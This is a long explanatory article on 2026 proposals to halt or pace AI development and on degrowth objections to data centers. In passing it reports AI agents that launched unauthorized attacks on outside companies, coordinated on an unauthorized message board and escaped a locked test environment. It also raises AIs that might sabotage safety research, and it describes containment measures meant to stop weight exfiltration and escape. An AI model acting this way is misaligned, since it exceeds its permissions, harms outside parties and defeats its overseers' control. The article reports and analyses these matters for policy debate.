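### Why the halt could last decades, and how it would begin

The draft sets no end date for the halt. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't know how hard it is to make superintelligence safe and want governments to prepare in case it is very hard. They also want time to deal with mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and the concentration of power. They think it would be easier to shorten a long halt than to extend one that proved too short.

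Governments might not lift the restrictions until safety researchers had spent years solving relevant problems and there was broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Both conditions would be hard to meet, because researchers would have to work mainly on models that existed when the halt began, or on small new ones, and success with those might not carry over to a much more capable system. The halt could then continue because nobody was allowed to do the experiments that would justify ending it, unless the technical body made exceptions for them.

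Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign the full agreement. They propose starting with measures that build confidence and make each country's AI work more visible, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Arms control has often developed this way. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for instance, left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

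Countries could also register chips in steps. They might bring data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents under inspection within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 over the following 30 days. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but a dishonest government could use the delay to hide chips.

### The companies these plans depend on

Every version of a halt depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants a ban on creating superintelligence, and its *Building the Pause Button* project studies how governments could enforce one. Because superintelligence would take a lot of hardware to build, the group thinks governments can prepare the means to stop it before they agree on when to do so.

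The narrowest point in the chip supply chain is lithography, the step in which a machine prints circuits onto silicon with light. ASML, the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, builds about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI breakout time*. Only the German company Zeiss can make their optics to the required precision. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so smuggling one would be difficult.

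TSMC makes the chips and also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its high-speed memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale, and concludes that governments could halt production altogether if they had to. Inspectors could identify AI chips by their large amount of high-speed memory, so TSMC could stop making them and continue making phone chips.

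A halt would take effect faster at some of these bottlenecks than at others. If ASML stopped deliveries, TSMC could keep using the machines it already owns, so a quick halt would have to apply to TSMC's factories or to the memory makers. China is also developing its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips, although it still depends on foreign parts.

Stopping chip production would not be enough by itself to stop large training runs. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Even if each of those chips is equivalent to several H100s, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could support dozens of such runs at once. Any plan for a halt therefore also has to deal with the chips that people already own.

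### Dismantling the supply chain

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, has proposed that governments agree to close the factories that make AI chips, along with key suppliers, and to collect and scrap the chips in data centers. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who handed in unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. Afterward they would watch former chip engineers to make sure nobody rebuilt the industry in secret.

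Krueger sees this as a way to avoid two worse outcomes. As dangerous AI gets cheaper to build, governments might gradually turn to mass surveillance to stop it, or they might do nothing until a disaster and then bomb data centers. He thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI itself, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years.

One clear advantage of dismantling over MIRI's plan is a much longer breakout time, the time a cheater would need to go from permitted AI to dangerous AI. A country with a data center full of H100s can begin a banned training run the day it decides to cheat. Scher and colleagues estimate that if it first had to rebuild the chip industry, it might need a decade or more, which would give others plenty of time to notice and intervene.

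Scrapping existing AI chips would take away most of the AI tools people now use, and safety researchers would lose the models they study. It is unclear how much of TSMC would have to close, since the company makes processors for many products besides AI systems. Scrapping could also increase the reward for cheating, because a government that hid 100,000 AI chips while everyone else gave theirs up would have a lead that no rival could quickly match.

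### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, Krueger and more than two dozen other researchers published a working paper on a less drastic plan, which they call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) describes these as chips that can only run approved AI models. Someone who stole or smuggled them could not use them to develop a more capable model.

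The plan has a transition period because designing the new chips and making enough of them would take time. Governments would meanwhile register the existing chips and check that nobody used them for large training runs. As inference-only chips became available, owners would phase out the old ones. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, who also co-wrote the paper, gives about ten years as the aim in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing.

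Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen defend the plan in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They argue that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training methods improve. They would allow internationally governed research sites where scientists could still use training chips for declared work. The weaknesses they list are that governments might lose patience, that the count of existing chips might be incomplete, and that the companies whose models won approval could become monopolists unless regulators stopped them.

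The hope that a pause would leave the AI economy largely intact has some support. In September, Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that growth would not slow materially if companies stopped developing new models, because current ones could keep serving customers. But he was talking about a pause in development, and the hardwired plan would also make chipmakers replace their most profitable products with a new kind of chip.

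### How a chip could be limited to inference

During inference, a chip reads the model's weights and uses them to calculate an answer. During training, it also works backward from an error to find out how each weight contributed to it, then writes a corrected value for each weight. An inference-only chip has to make at least one of these two additional steps impractical. Leaving out features designed for training isn't enough, because the backward step consists mostly of the same kind of multiplication as inference.

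The most secure approach is to build the weights into the chip's physical structure. The Canadian company Taalas already does this to save energy. Its first product, the HC1, contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model with 8 billion weights. The factory etches the weights permanently into the silicon, so nobody can load a different model. *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by a group that includes the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon, proposes a similar design, so interest in the idea extends beyond the West.

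A second approach uses a programmable chip that runs only models with a valid digital signature. Owners could then switch between approved models, but the restriction would depend on keeping the signing keys secret and stopping owners from tampering with the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that ways of enforcing rules inside chips remain largely policy proposals, not designs engineers could build. Designers could add other obstacles, such as slow connections between chips, but these would only make large training runs less efficient.

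### What remains unproven

The hardwired approach has not yet worked at the size of a frontier model. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights on a chip of 815 square millimeters, close to the largest that current lithography machines can print. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. At the HC1's density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, each with a different pattern. More advanced manufacturing would reduce that number, but nobody yet knows how much such a system would cost or how fast it would run.

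The chips would also be inflexible. Analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* warned that a company using Taalas's chips has to buy different hardware if it wants a different model. They think the chips are useful mainly for stable, high-volume work such as fraud detection. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out that a pause would remove much of this problem, because models would go out of date more slowly.

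A pause would not help if somebody found a dangerous fault in an approved model, because the weights in a hardwired chip can't be corrected the way a company can correct a model that runs on ordinary chips. The HC1 has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra numbers that adjust the model's behavior. These might correct some faults, but they could also let users undo safety training. Models like Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra have carried out attacks that nobody authorized, so it would matter a great deal which model goes into millions of chips.

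Capabilities could also keep rising without any new training, because existing models could use more inference on each task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a rule of thumb for one scenario, in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute:

effective gain = training gain × (inference gain)<sup>0.7</sup>

If training compute did not increase, using 100 times as much inference on each task would be equivalent to training with about 25 times as much compute. Forethought warns against relying too heavily on such formulas, because the benefit depends on the task. But a decade of producing inference-only chips could supply much of the extra inference. The approved models could also use that inference to work on better training methods, which would help anyone who had hidden a stock of older chips.

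The hardwired pause addresses the worry that chips already installed could be used at any time to run dangerous models. A hardwired chip can't run a newer or stolen model, so the number of copies of such a model would depend on how many programmable chips were left. This protection would arrive slowly, because nearly all chips would still be programmable for the first few years. During that time, the plan would rely on the same inspections as MIRI's plan.

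### Where supporters of a halt disagree

The three plans share a goal but differ on what people could keep.

| | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause | Dismantling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI chips | Stay in use under inspection | Stay under inspection, then phased out | Scrapped |
| New AI chips | Allowed if tracked, possibly capped | Inference-only | None |
| Current models | Keep running | Approved models keep running | Mostly stop |
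| Length | As long as necessary, possibly decades | About ten years | Indefinite |

The disagreement about existing chips depends on how much people trust inspection. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could detect a violation and governments would act in time, so they aren't convinced that a longer breakout time is worth losing all AI chips. People who expect inspectors to miss violations, or governments to hesitate, have more reason to want the chips gone. The 2026 evidence somewhat supports the skeptics, because AI agents have made inference harder to monitor and more useful for research.

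Supporters also disagree about which part of the industry is easiest to control. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that governments should focus on manufacturing because chip factories are harder to hide than data centers, which are easy to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their view is more plausible for training runs as large as today's. If better methods allowed dangerous runs on a few hundred chips, the case for focusing on manufacturing would be the stronger one, although the chips already sold by then might be enough for such runs.

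Supporters of a halt disagree about whether to keep running current models, for political as well as technical reasons. Many voters and businesses would be more likely to accept a halt if they could keep the tools they use now. Rodriguez argues that today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy. But someone could break the rules at any data center left open to run these models, and its owners would have a financial interest in looser rules.

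Another question is whether the United States should stop first. Krueger says most Americans support a pause by American companies even before Congress acts. Holliday thinks the country could pause alone for a time and that doing so might interest China in an agreement. By MIRI's 2025 estimate, the United States would have about six months to learn whether China was interested.

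## The position that growth should be paced under inspection

Supporters of pacing share much of the halt camp's fear, but they want AI development to continue at a speed that safety work can match, with outsiders checking what the companies do. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes the aim as "flattening the curve" of AI progress. Society would let AI advance quickly while it felt secure and slow it down when institutions could not cope. Leicht prefers this to a pause, after which he thinks development would only resume in a worse position. But he warns that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice. A government could limit what models can do, how much compute goes into research, or when companies may release products, and any of these limits would still let the number of chips grow.

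The most detailed proposal so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Plan A* is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and describes year by year what might happen if the United States made only good decisions while other countries behaved as they normally would.

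### Plan A's deal on chips

Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will be able to do all of AI research by the end of 2028, according to his interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In the Plan A scenario, a US president responds to the speed of progress by offering China a deal. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because its leaders have similar worries about losing control and because, with China behind, an enforced tie would suit it.

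The deal has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and tell each other where the existing ones are. They would then move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, so the governments could post auditors in the factories and order the companies to sell only to licensed customers. Large data centers are hard to hide, and sales records would lead to most of the remaining chips, though a small share would probably stay hidden.

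Auditors would also need devices that show what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks these would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first set would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data center. Monitoring a $32 billion site like the one in Abilene would therefore cost $32 million to $320 million, much less than a halt would cost the owner.

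Each country would keep regulating its own companies, but the companies would have to publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing. Conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo gives two main reasons for this openness in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox. Outside researchers could find safety problems sooner, and the public could learn what values a company was building into its AIs. Companies and countries that lag behind would also catch up, which Kokotajlo welcomes because he fears a world in which a few chief executives or a single president control all the most capable AI.

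### A rising ceiling and then a pause

In the early 2030s, the United States and China would speed up training again under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which they would raise together. Existing companies would still train the models and sell access to them worldwide. In the mid-2030s, when AI reached the level of the best human experts, the two governments would stop raising the ceiling and use very large numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

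The authors' case for safety rests mainly on containment, and they don't assume that these expert-level AIs would be trustworthy. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the data centers' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behavior and report it to people. Researchers would also build some deliberately misaligned AIs, under tight control, to test whether they could escape. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes first.

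In about 2040, once governments were very confident that the AIs were aligned, they would give the AIs the final say over a few critical matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people kept making ordinary policy. In the story, takeoff begins soon afterward, but it could come later. Alexander writes that if the aligned AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence would be safe, people should give them that time. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

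### Compute keeps growing

Plan A pauses capabilities but not the growth of compute. In the mid-2030s the number of AIs doubles once or twice a year. The economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries later agree to cap its growth at one doubling a year, which they enforce with tradable permits for compute. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The rest live well on a citizens' dividend, which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices.

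"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people who want abundance have to avoid the risks. Alexander goes further and calls deliberate limits on technological progress historically one of the worst possible bets. He expects the slow world of Plan A to grow faster than the world most opponents of a slowdown imagine.

Even if the stock of chips only doubled each year, which is slower than its growth in 2026, it would be about a thousand times larger after a decade. Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down, companies could resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as they would otherwise have had, and AI would advance even faster than if nobody had paused. If the deal failed, he therefore wants the two sides to destroy the data centers built after it was made. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips. They could also build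 in third countries, with American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a strike on them would be less likely to start a world war.

It is hard to know whether governments would actually destroy the new data centers if the deal broke. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, AIs do most of the work and pay for the dividend, so destroying the data centers would ruin the economy. Fear of that outcome might keep both sides from breaking the deal, but it would also give them a strong reason not to follow through if the deal broke anyway. MIRI's optional cap on chip production would avoid much of this problem because the extra compute would never accumulate.

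The plan would slow the improvement of methods instead. If a new method made it possible to train dangerous AI on a few chips, someone could do it in secret, whereas progress that depends on huge numbers of chips is easier to see. Some people who like the plan's general approach would rather restrict the supply of chips tightly and accept that methods will improve. The choice depends partly on how much AI can improve through better methods without more compute.

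### Why the authors reject a permanent halt

*Introducing Plan A* favors paced growth over a full stop mainly because agreements between rivals tend to break down. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. If governments stopped AI development and their agreement failed before they made progress on safety, they would face the same risks as before. A secret project using hidden chips might also succeed if it had enough time.

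Inspection would also get harder as dangerous AI came to need less hardware. Alexander thinks preventing this altogether could require authoritarian measures or a general slowdown of the economy. He also points to dangers that AI could help people avoid, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The longer a halt lasted, the more these would matter compared with the danger from AI. He concludes that a delay should last decades at most.

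These reasons are strong objections to a halt that leaves existing chips in place and research unrestricted. They are weaker against a plan that also restricts research on methods or dismantles chip factories, because a cheater would then need much longer to build anything dangerous. The strongest objection is that the time gained might be wasted, and its strength depends on whether safety research can progress without more capable AI to study and to do the work.

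The authors don't claim that Plan A is likely or safe. They put the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone and defends it only as better than the alternatives.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the concessions that would attract China to the plan, such as access to American methods and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Other critics called chip tracking an Orwellian dystopia. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this objection to Silicon Valley's habit of treating obvious regulation as something only a world dictatorship could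 enforce. The plan would also be a serious mistake if superintelligence were still far away, as Alexander concedes. He writes that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

Kokotajlo also supports smaller steps that the United States could take alone before inviting China to match them. One is a rule that companies use at most 20% of their compute for research and development and the rest to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between the two in 2025, so this rule would have cut its research share by about 60%. It would directly slow the work that Kokotajlo considers most dangerous while leaving most of the AI industry's business alone. One problem with enforcing it is that AI agents doing research also count as users of inference.

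### The employees' letter

Workers at the leading companies have asked for something less specific. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development if necessary. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight puts the number of agents at about 1,200 in *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board that nobody had authorized.

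A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI could bring a much better future, but that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They added that society might need "the option to buy time" (Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

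The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Fortune (2026) reported that they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

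The support of so many insiders is good evidence that fear of automated AI research extends beyond outside critics. It is weaker evidence for any particular policy, because the signers asked for the means to slow down without saying when to use them. Some signers went further in their own comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required coordination to slow the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

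### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published a more concrete plan on September 12. In it, pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Amodei says this doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

Amodei's first step is to place independent evaluators inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. They would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and they would report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

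The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. This could violate antitrust law in the United States. Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat the agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions protect companies only in part. Amodei therefore wants the government to help, either by regulating all frontier companies or by granting a waiver.

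The third step is coordination with China and other authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on the Cold War agreements that capped Soviet and American missiles. The article's objection is that satellites could count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, so compliance might still be verifiable, but China would have to admit them or accept monitoring devices like those in Plan A.

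Amodei would deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment during a slowdown, so that American companies could take more time without losing their lead. This conflicts with Plan A, in which Chinese companies catch up. Amodei's approach requires less trust from Washington, but it gives Beijing less reason to slow down.

Since then, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has outlined a possible law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators in. It would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Amodei wants to control how fast American companies turn compute into more capable models, while export controls limit the compute available to China. Neither essay makes a smaller stock of chips the goal.

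### What the companies have done

Other company leaders responded within two days. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators at OpenAI. He added that companies could begin without an antitrust exemption or a new law. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, said the details needed work, and pointed to his company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body, as The Indian Express reported in *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

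Musk later qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, which arises inside the companies as AI builds better AI. It would also widen the gap between what the companies have and what the public knows, which Kokotajlo wants to keep small.

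OpenAI's pause after the July incident delayed GPT-6 Astra by just over two weeks. In mid-September the company's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold until new safeguards were ready. Anthropic later announced a delay of at least six weeks before training its next model. These delays matter in a close race, but they are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

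Progress on evaluators has been uneven. Anthropic had begun working with them by November, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar steps across the industry. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. This gap is serious because Amodei relies on the evaluators to verify every other promise.

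None of these measures slows the purchase of chips. Anthropic can admit evaluators and delay a training run while still carrying out its deals for $500 billion in compute. If installed chips are dangerous in themselves, because they could run many copies of a dangerous model, that danger keeps growing under the companies' version of pacing.

### Whose interests pacing serves

Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom and grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. The investor David Sacks said companies that feared superintelligence could simply agree not to build it, and accused them of demanding their preferred regulations in return. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI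 company Cohere, called the proposed exemption from competition rules "a cartel by any other name".

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, argues that only large companies could afford to comply with the new rules. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

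Amodei told Fortune (2026) in August that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, or apply only to the most capable models. The letter's signers would answer Sacks that a company that stopped alone would fall behind rivals that didn't.

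The parts of Amodei's plan would affect competition differently. A speed limit that applied only to frontier models would let smaller companies close the gap, which is against Anthropic's interest. Letting the leading companies agree on their own pace could protect them from one another, and expensive inspections could keep newcomers out. The charge of self-interest is therefore strongest against private agreements and against evaluators whom the companies choose and pay. A public regulator that appointed the evaluators and billed the companies would address much of that concern. The charge also has little force against Plan A, which comes from people who don't run an AI company and want the leaders' rivals to catch up.

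### Carlsmith's case for the ability to restrain AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in late 2025, gives a more general argument for preparing to slow down. In two essays from 2025, *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* and *AI for AI Safety*, he argues that to develop advanced AI without disaster, a society has to make progress on safety and judge how dangerous the next step would be. It also needs what he calls capability restraint, the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. Without that ability, nobody could act on even a perfect warning.

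Carlsmith thinks there may be a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to help greatly with safety but can't yet take power from people. Such AIs could do alignment research, test other models, and help governments negotiate and verify agreements. Restraint would give people more time with AIs in that range. This is close to the reasoning behind Plan A's pause, though Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a particular treaty or date.

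He grants that the approach could fail. People might be unable to tell good safety research from bad, or the AIs might sabotage the work while appearing to help. AIs capable enough to be useful might already be dangerous. There might also be too little time, or companies might spend too little of their AI labor on safety. These doubts weaken the case for relying on AI to solve alignment more than the case for restraint. If AIs are poor safety researchers, people will need more time, and so a stronger ability to stop.

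### Where pacing and a halt part ways

Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement begin with similar steps. Governments would find the chips, gather them into inspected sites and monitor how their owners use them. Supporters of the two plans disagree mainly about whether to build much more capable AI during the time this gains.

Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers alone would probably not solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years. Supporters of a halt doubt that anyone could safely reach that point. Some critics of Plan A expect millions of genius-level AIs to escape human control under any rules. The attack on Hugging Face gives this worry some support, because much weaker agents escaped from a locked test environment. But OpenAI's test was far less closely guarded than the data centers in Plan A would be, so the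 incident shows that containment takes great care but does not show that it is impossible.

Amodei disagrees with the halt camp more deeply than Kokotajlo does. He calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development wasn't possible. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely or how he would find out if he was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined it. Authoritarian states would then not be a reason to keep building, and the argument would be about how safe AI can be and how much people would lose by waiting.

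The two camps also differ on how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction too high, while Kokotajlo would accept about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A because he thinks every other course is worse. A supporter of a halt could accept his estimate and still reject the plan, arguing that a halt could bring the risk lower. Kokotajlo's reply depends on how long a halt would last. If it collapsed before anyone had solved alignment, the race that both camps want to avoid would resume.

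## The degrowth and democratic case for limits

Most people who want to halt or slow the growth of AI computing power would accept more data centers once AI was safe. Two other groups would still object, because their concerns don't depend on AI escaping human control. Advocates of degrowth think rich economies already use too much energy and material. Critics of corporate power think a few companies are imposing this infrastructure on people who never agreed to it.

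### Ecological limits and the idea of enough

The anthropologist Jason Hickel, one of the best-known advocates of degrowth, wants a planned cut in energy and resource use that also reduces inequality. He would shrink industries that do a lot of damage for little benefit, such as SUV manufacturing, and expand others, such as health care. In a recession, output falls without anyone choosing which industries shrink or grow. GDP might well fall under a degrowth plan, but Hickel regards that as a side effect.

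The case for degrowth starts from ecological limits. Economic growth has so far required more energy and materials, and the Earth can supply only limited amounts of them and absorb only limited waste. The best-known attempt to model this is the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. According to an essay in Common Dreams, the book's simulated world economies grew for decades until they ran into resource depletion, pollution or crop failures, and then output and population fell steeply, even in versions with rapid gains in efficiency. In a no-growth version, both declined but leveled off. The result depends heavily on what the model assumes about resources and technology, and economists have disputed those assumptions since the book appeared.

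*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a 2026 conference paper, applies similar reasoning to AI by considering what would happen if AI raised the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. Electricity use would then grow a thousandfold in about 49 years instead of about 234. Even enormous resources run out quickly at such a rate. But 15% is far above current forecasts. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, expects world electricity demand to grow by 3.6% a year until 2030, including the AI boom. The paper therefore makes a good argument against endless exponential growth, but its arithmetic is weak evidence about AI's current effects.

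Degrowth writers call the aim of having enough "sufficiency". For AI, this means asking what people need computing power for before building more of it. Four European campaigners take this approach in *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues, 2026). They object that the European Commission wants to triple the continent's data center capacity without showing why Europe needs it or how companies use the capacity they already have. They say many existing data centers are underused.

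Sufficiency is harder to apply to computing than to cars. A government can discourage SUVs and leave buses alone, but the same chips can analyze medical scans or write advertisements. A planner would have to judge the uses of computing as well as the data centers, or limit total computing power and let users compete for it.

### The rebound effect

Degrowth writers use the rebound effect to challenge the usual answer to ecological worries, which is that AI can grow without using more power if chips do more work with each unit of electricity. When greater efficiency makes a service cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use cancels some or all of the saving. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in which better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power was worth using in many more places.

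Suppose an AI service answers a billion requests a day and each one takes a watt-hour of electricity, or 1,000 megawatt-hours in all. A better method then halves the computation per request, and the company halves its price. If customers made the same number of requests, the company would save 500 megawatt-hours a day. The rebound is the part of that expected saving that extra use cancels:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

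| Requests per day at the lower price | Electricity per day | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 500 MWh | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 750 MWh | 50% |
| 2 billion | 1,000 MWh | 100% |
| 3 billion | 1,500 MWh | 200% |

Total electricity use depends on how strongly customers respond to the price. If halving the price less than doubles the number of requests, the better method still saves electricity, but if requests more than double, total use goes up.

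AI companies keep finding new uses for cheaper computation, so a large rebound is plausible, but it is hard to prove. Data centers' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025 even though AI chips get more efficient every year. But demand for AI might have grown just as fast without better chips, and electricity use would then have risen even more. To measure the rebound, a researcher would have to know how much AI people would have used at the old price.

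Savings on electricity alone probably cause little rebound through prices, because power costs so little compared with the chips. Methods and chips that do more work for the same money matter more. A limited grid connection can also cause a rebound without any change in price. Where an owner has more demand than power, more efficient chips will do more work on the same connection and use just as much electricity.

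Degrowth writers conclude that only a limit on total electricity use can guarantee a saving. Engineers would still have good reason to improve efficiency under such a limit, but the benefit would be more computation from the same amount of electricity.

### What data centers use and emit

Data centers used roughly 500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA expects this to double to 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency expects AI facilities to cause about three quarters of the increase. It also tracked 93 large sites built for AI. Their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and should reach about 50 gigawatts once the sites are complete.

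Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* reports, from the same outlook, that carbon emissions from data centers will rise by 70% by 2030. Electricity use doubles over that time, so each kilowatt-hour would cause about 15% less carbon dioxide than now. Degrowth writers expect this pattern, in which an industry gets cleaner but grows so fast that its total emissions still rise.

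The sources of electricity for AI data centers vary by region. The IEA expects that by 2030, coal will supply about half of it in China, natural gas about 60% in the United States, and renewables about 70% in Europe.

Gas plants run for decades, so plants built for today's data center boom could keep emitting long after it ends. By August 2026, developers had planned about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants linked to American data centers, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. That is nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas capacity. Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, cites research that puts the upper bound on emissions from planned American data centers at 662 million tons a year, or 45% of what the country's power industry emits, though the International Energy Agency expects that companies will not build everything they have planned. Before companies commit to these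 emissions, Nelder wants a public debate about whether AI's benefits justify them.

Data centers also consumed 885 billion liters of water in 2025, according to the IEA figures in madata.gr's *ΙΕΑ*. They used only 240 billion liters on site, about half a cup a day for each internet user. Generating their electricity took nearly 40% of the total, and chipmaking and fuel supply accounted for much of the rest. Better cooling would therefore reduce only a minority of the water use, and switching to wind and solar power could save more. The harm also depends on location, and about 30% of existing and planned capacity is in places where water supplies are already under heavy pressure.

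### The Limits to AI Act

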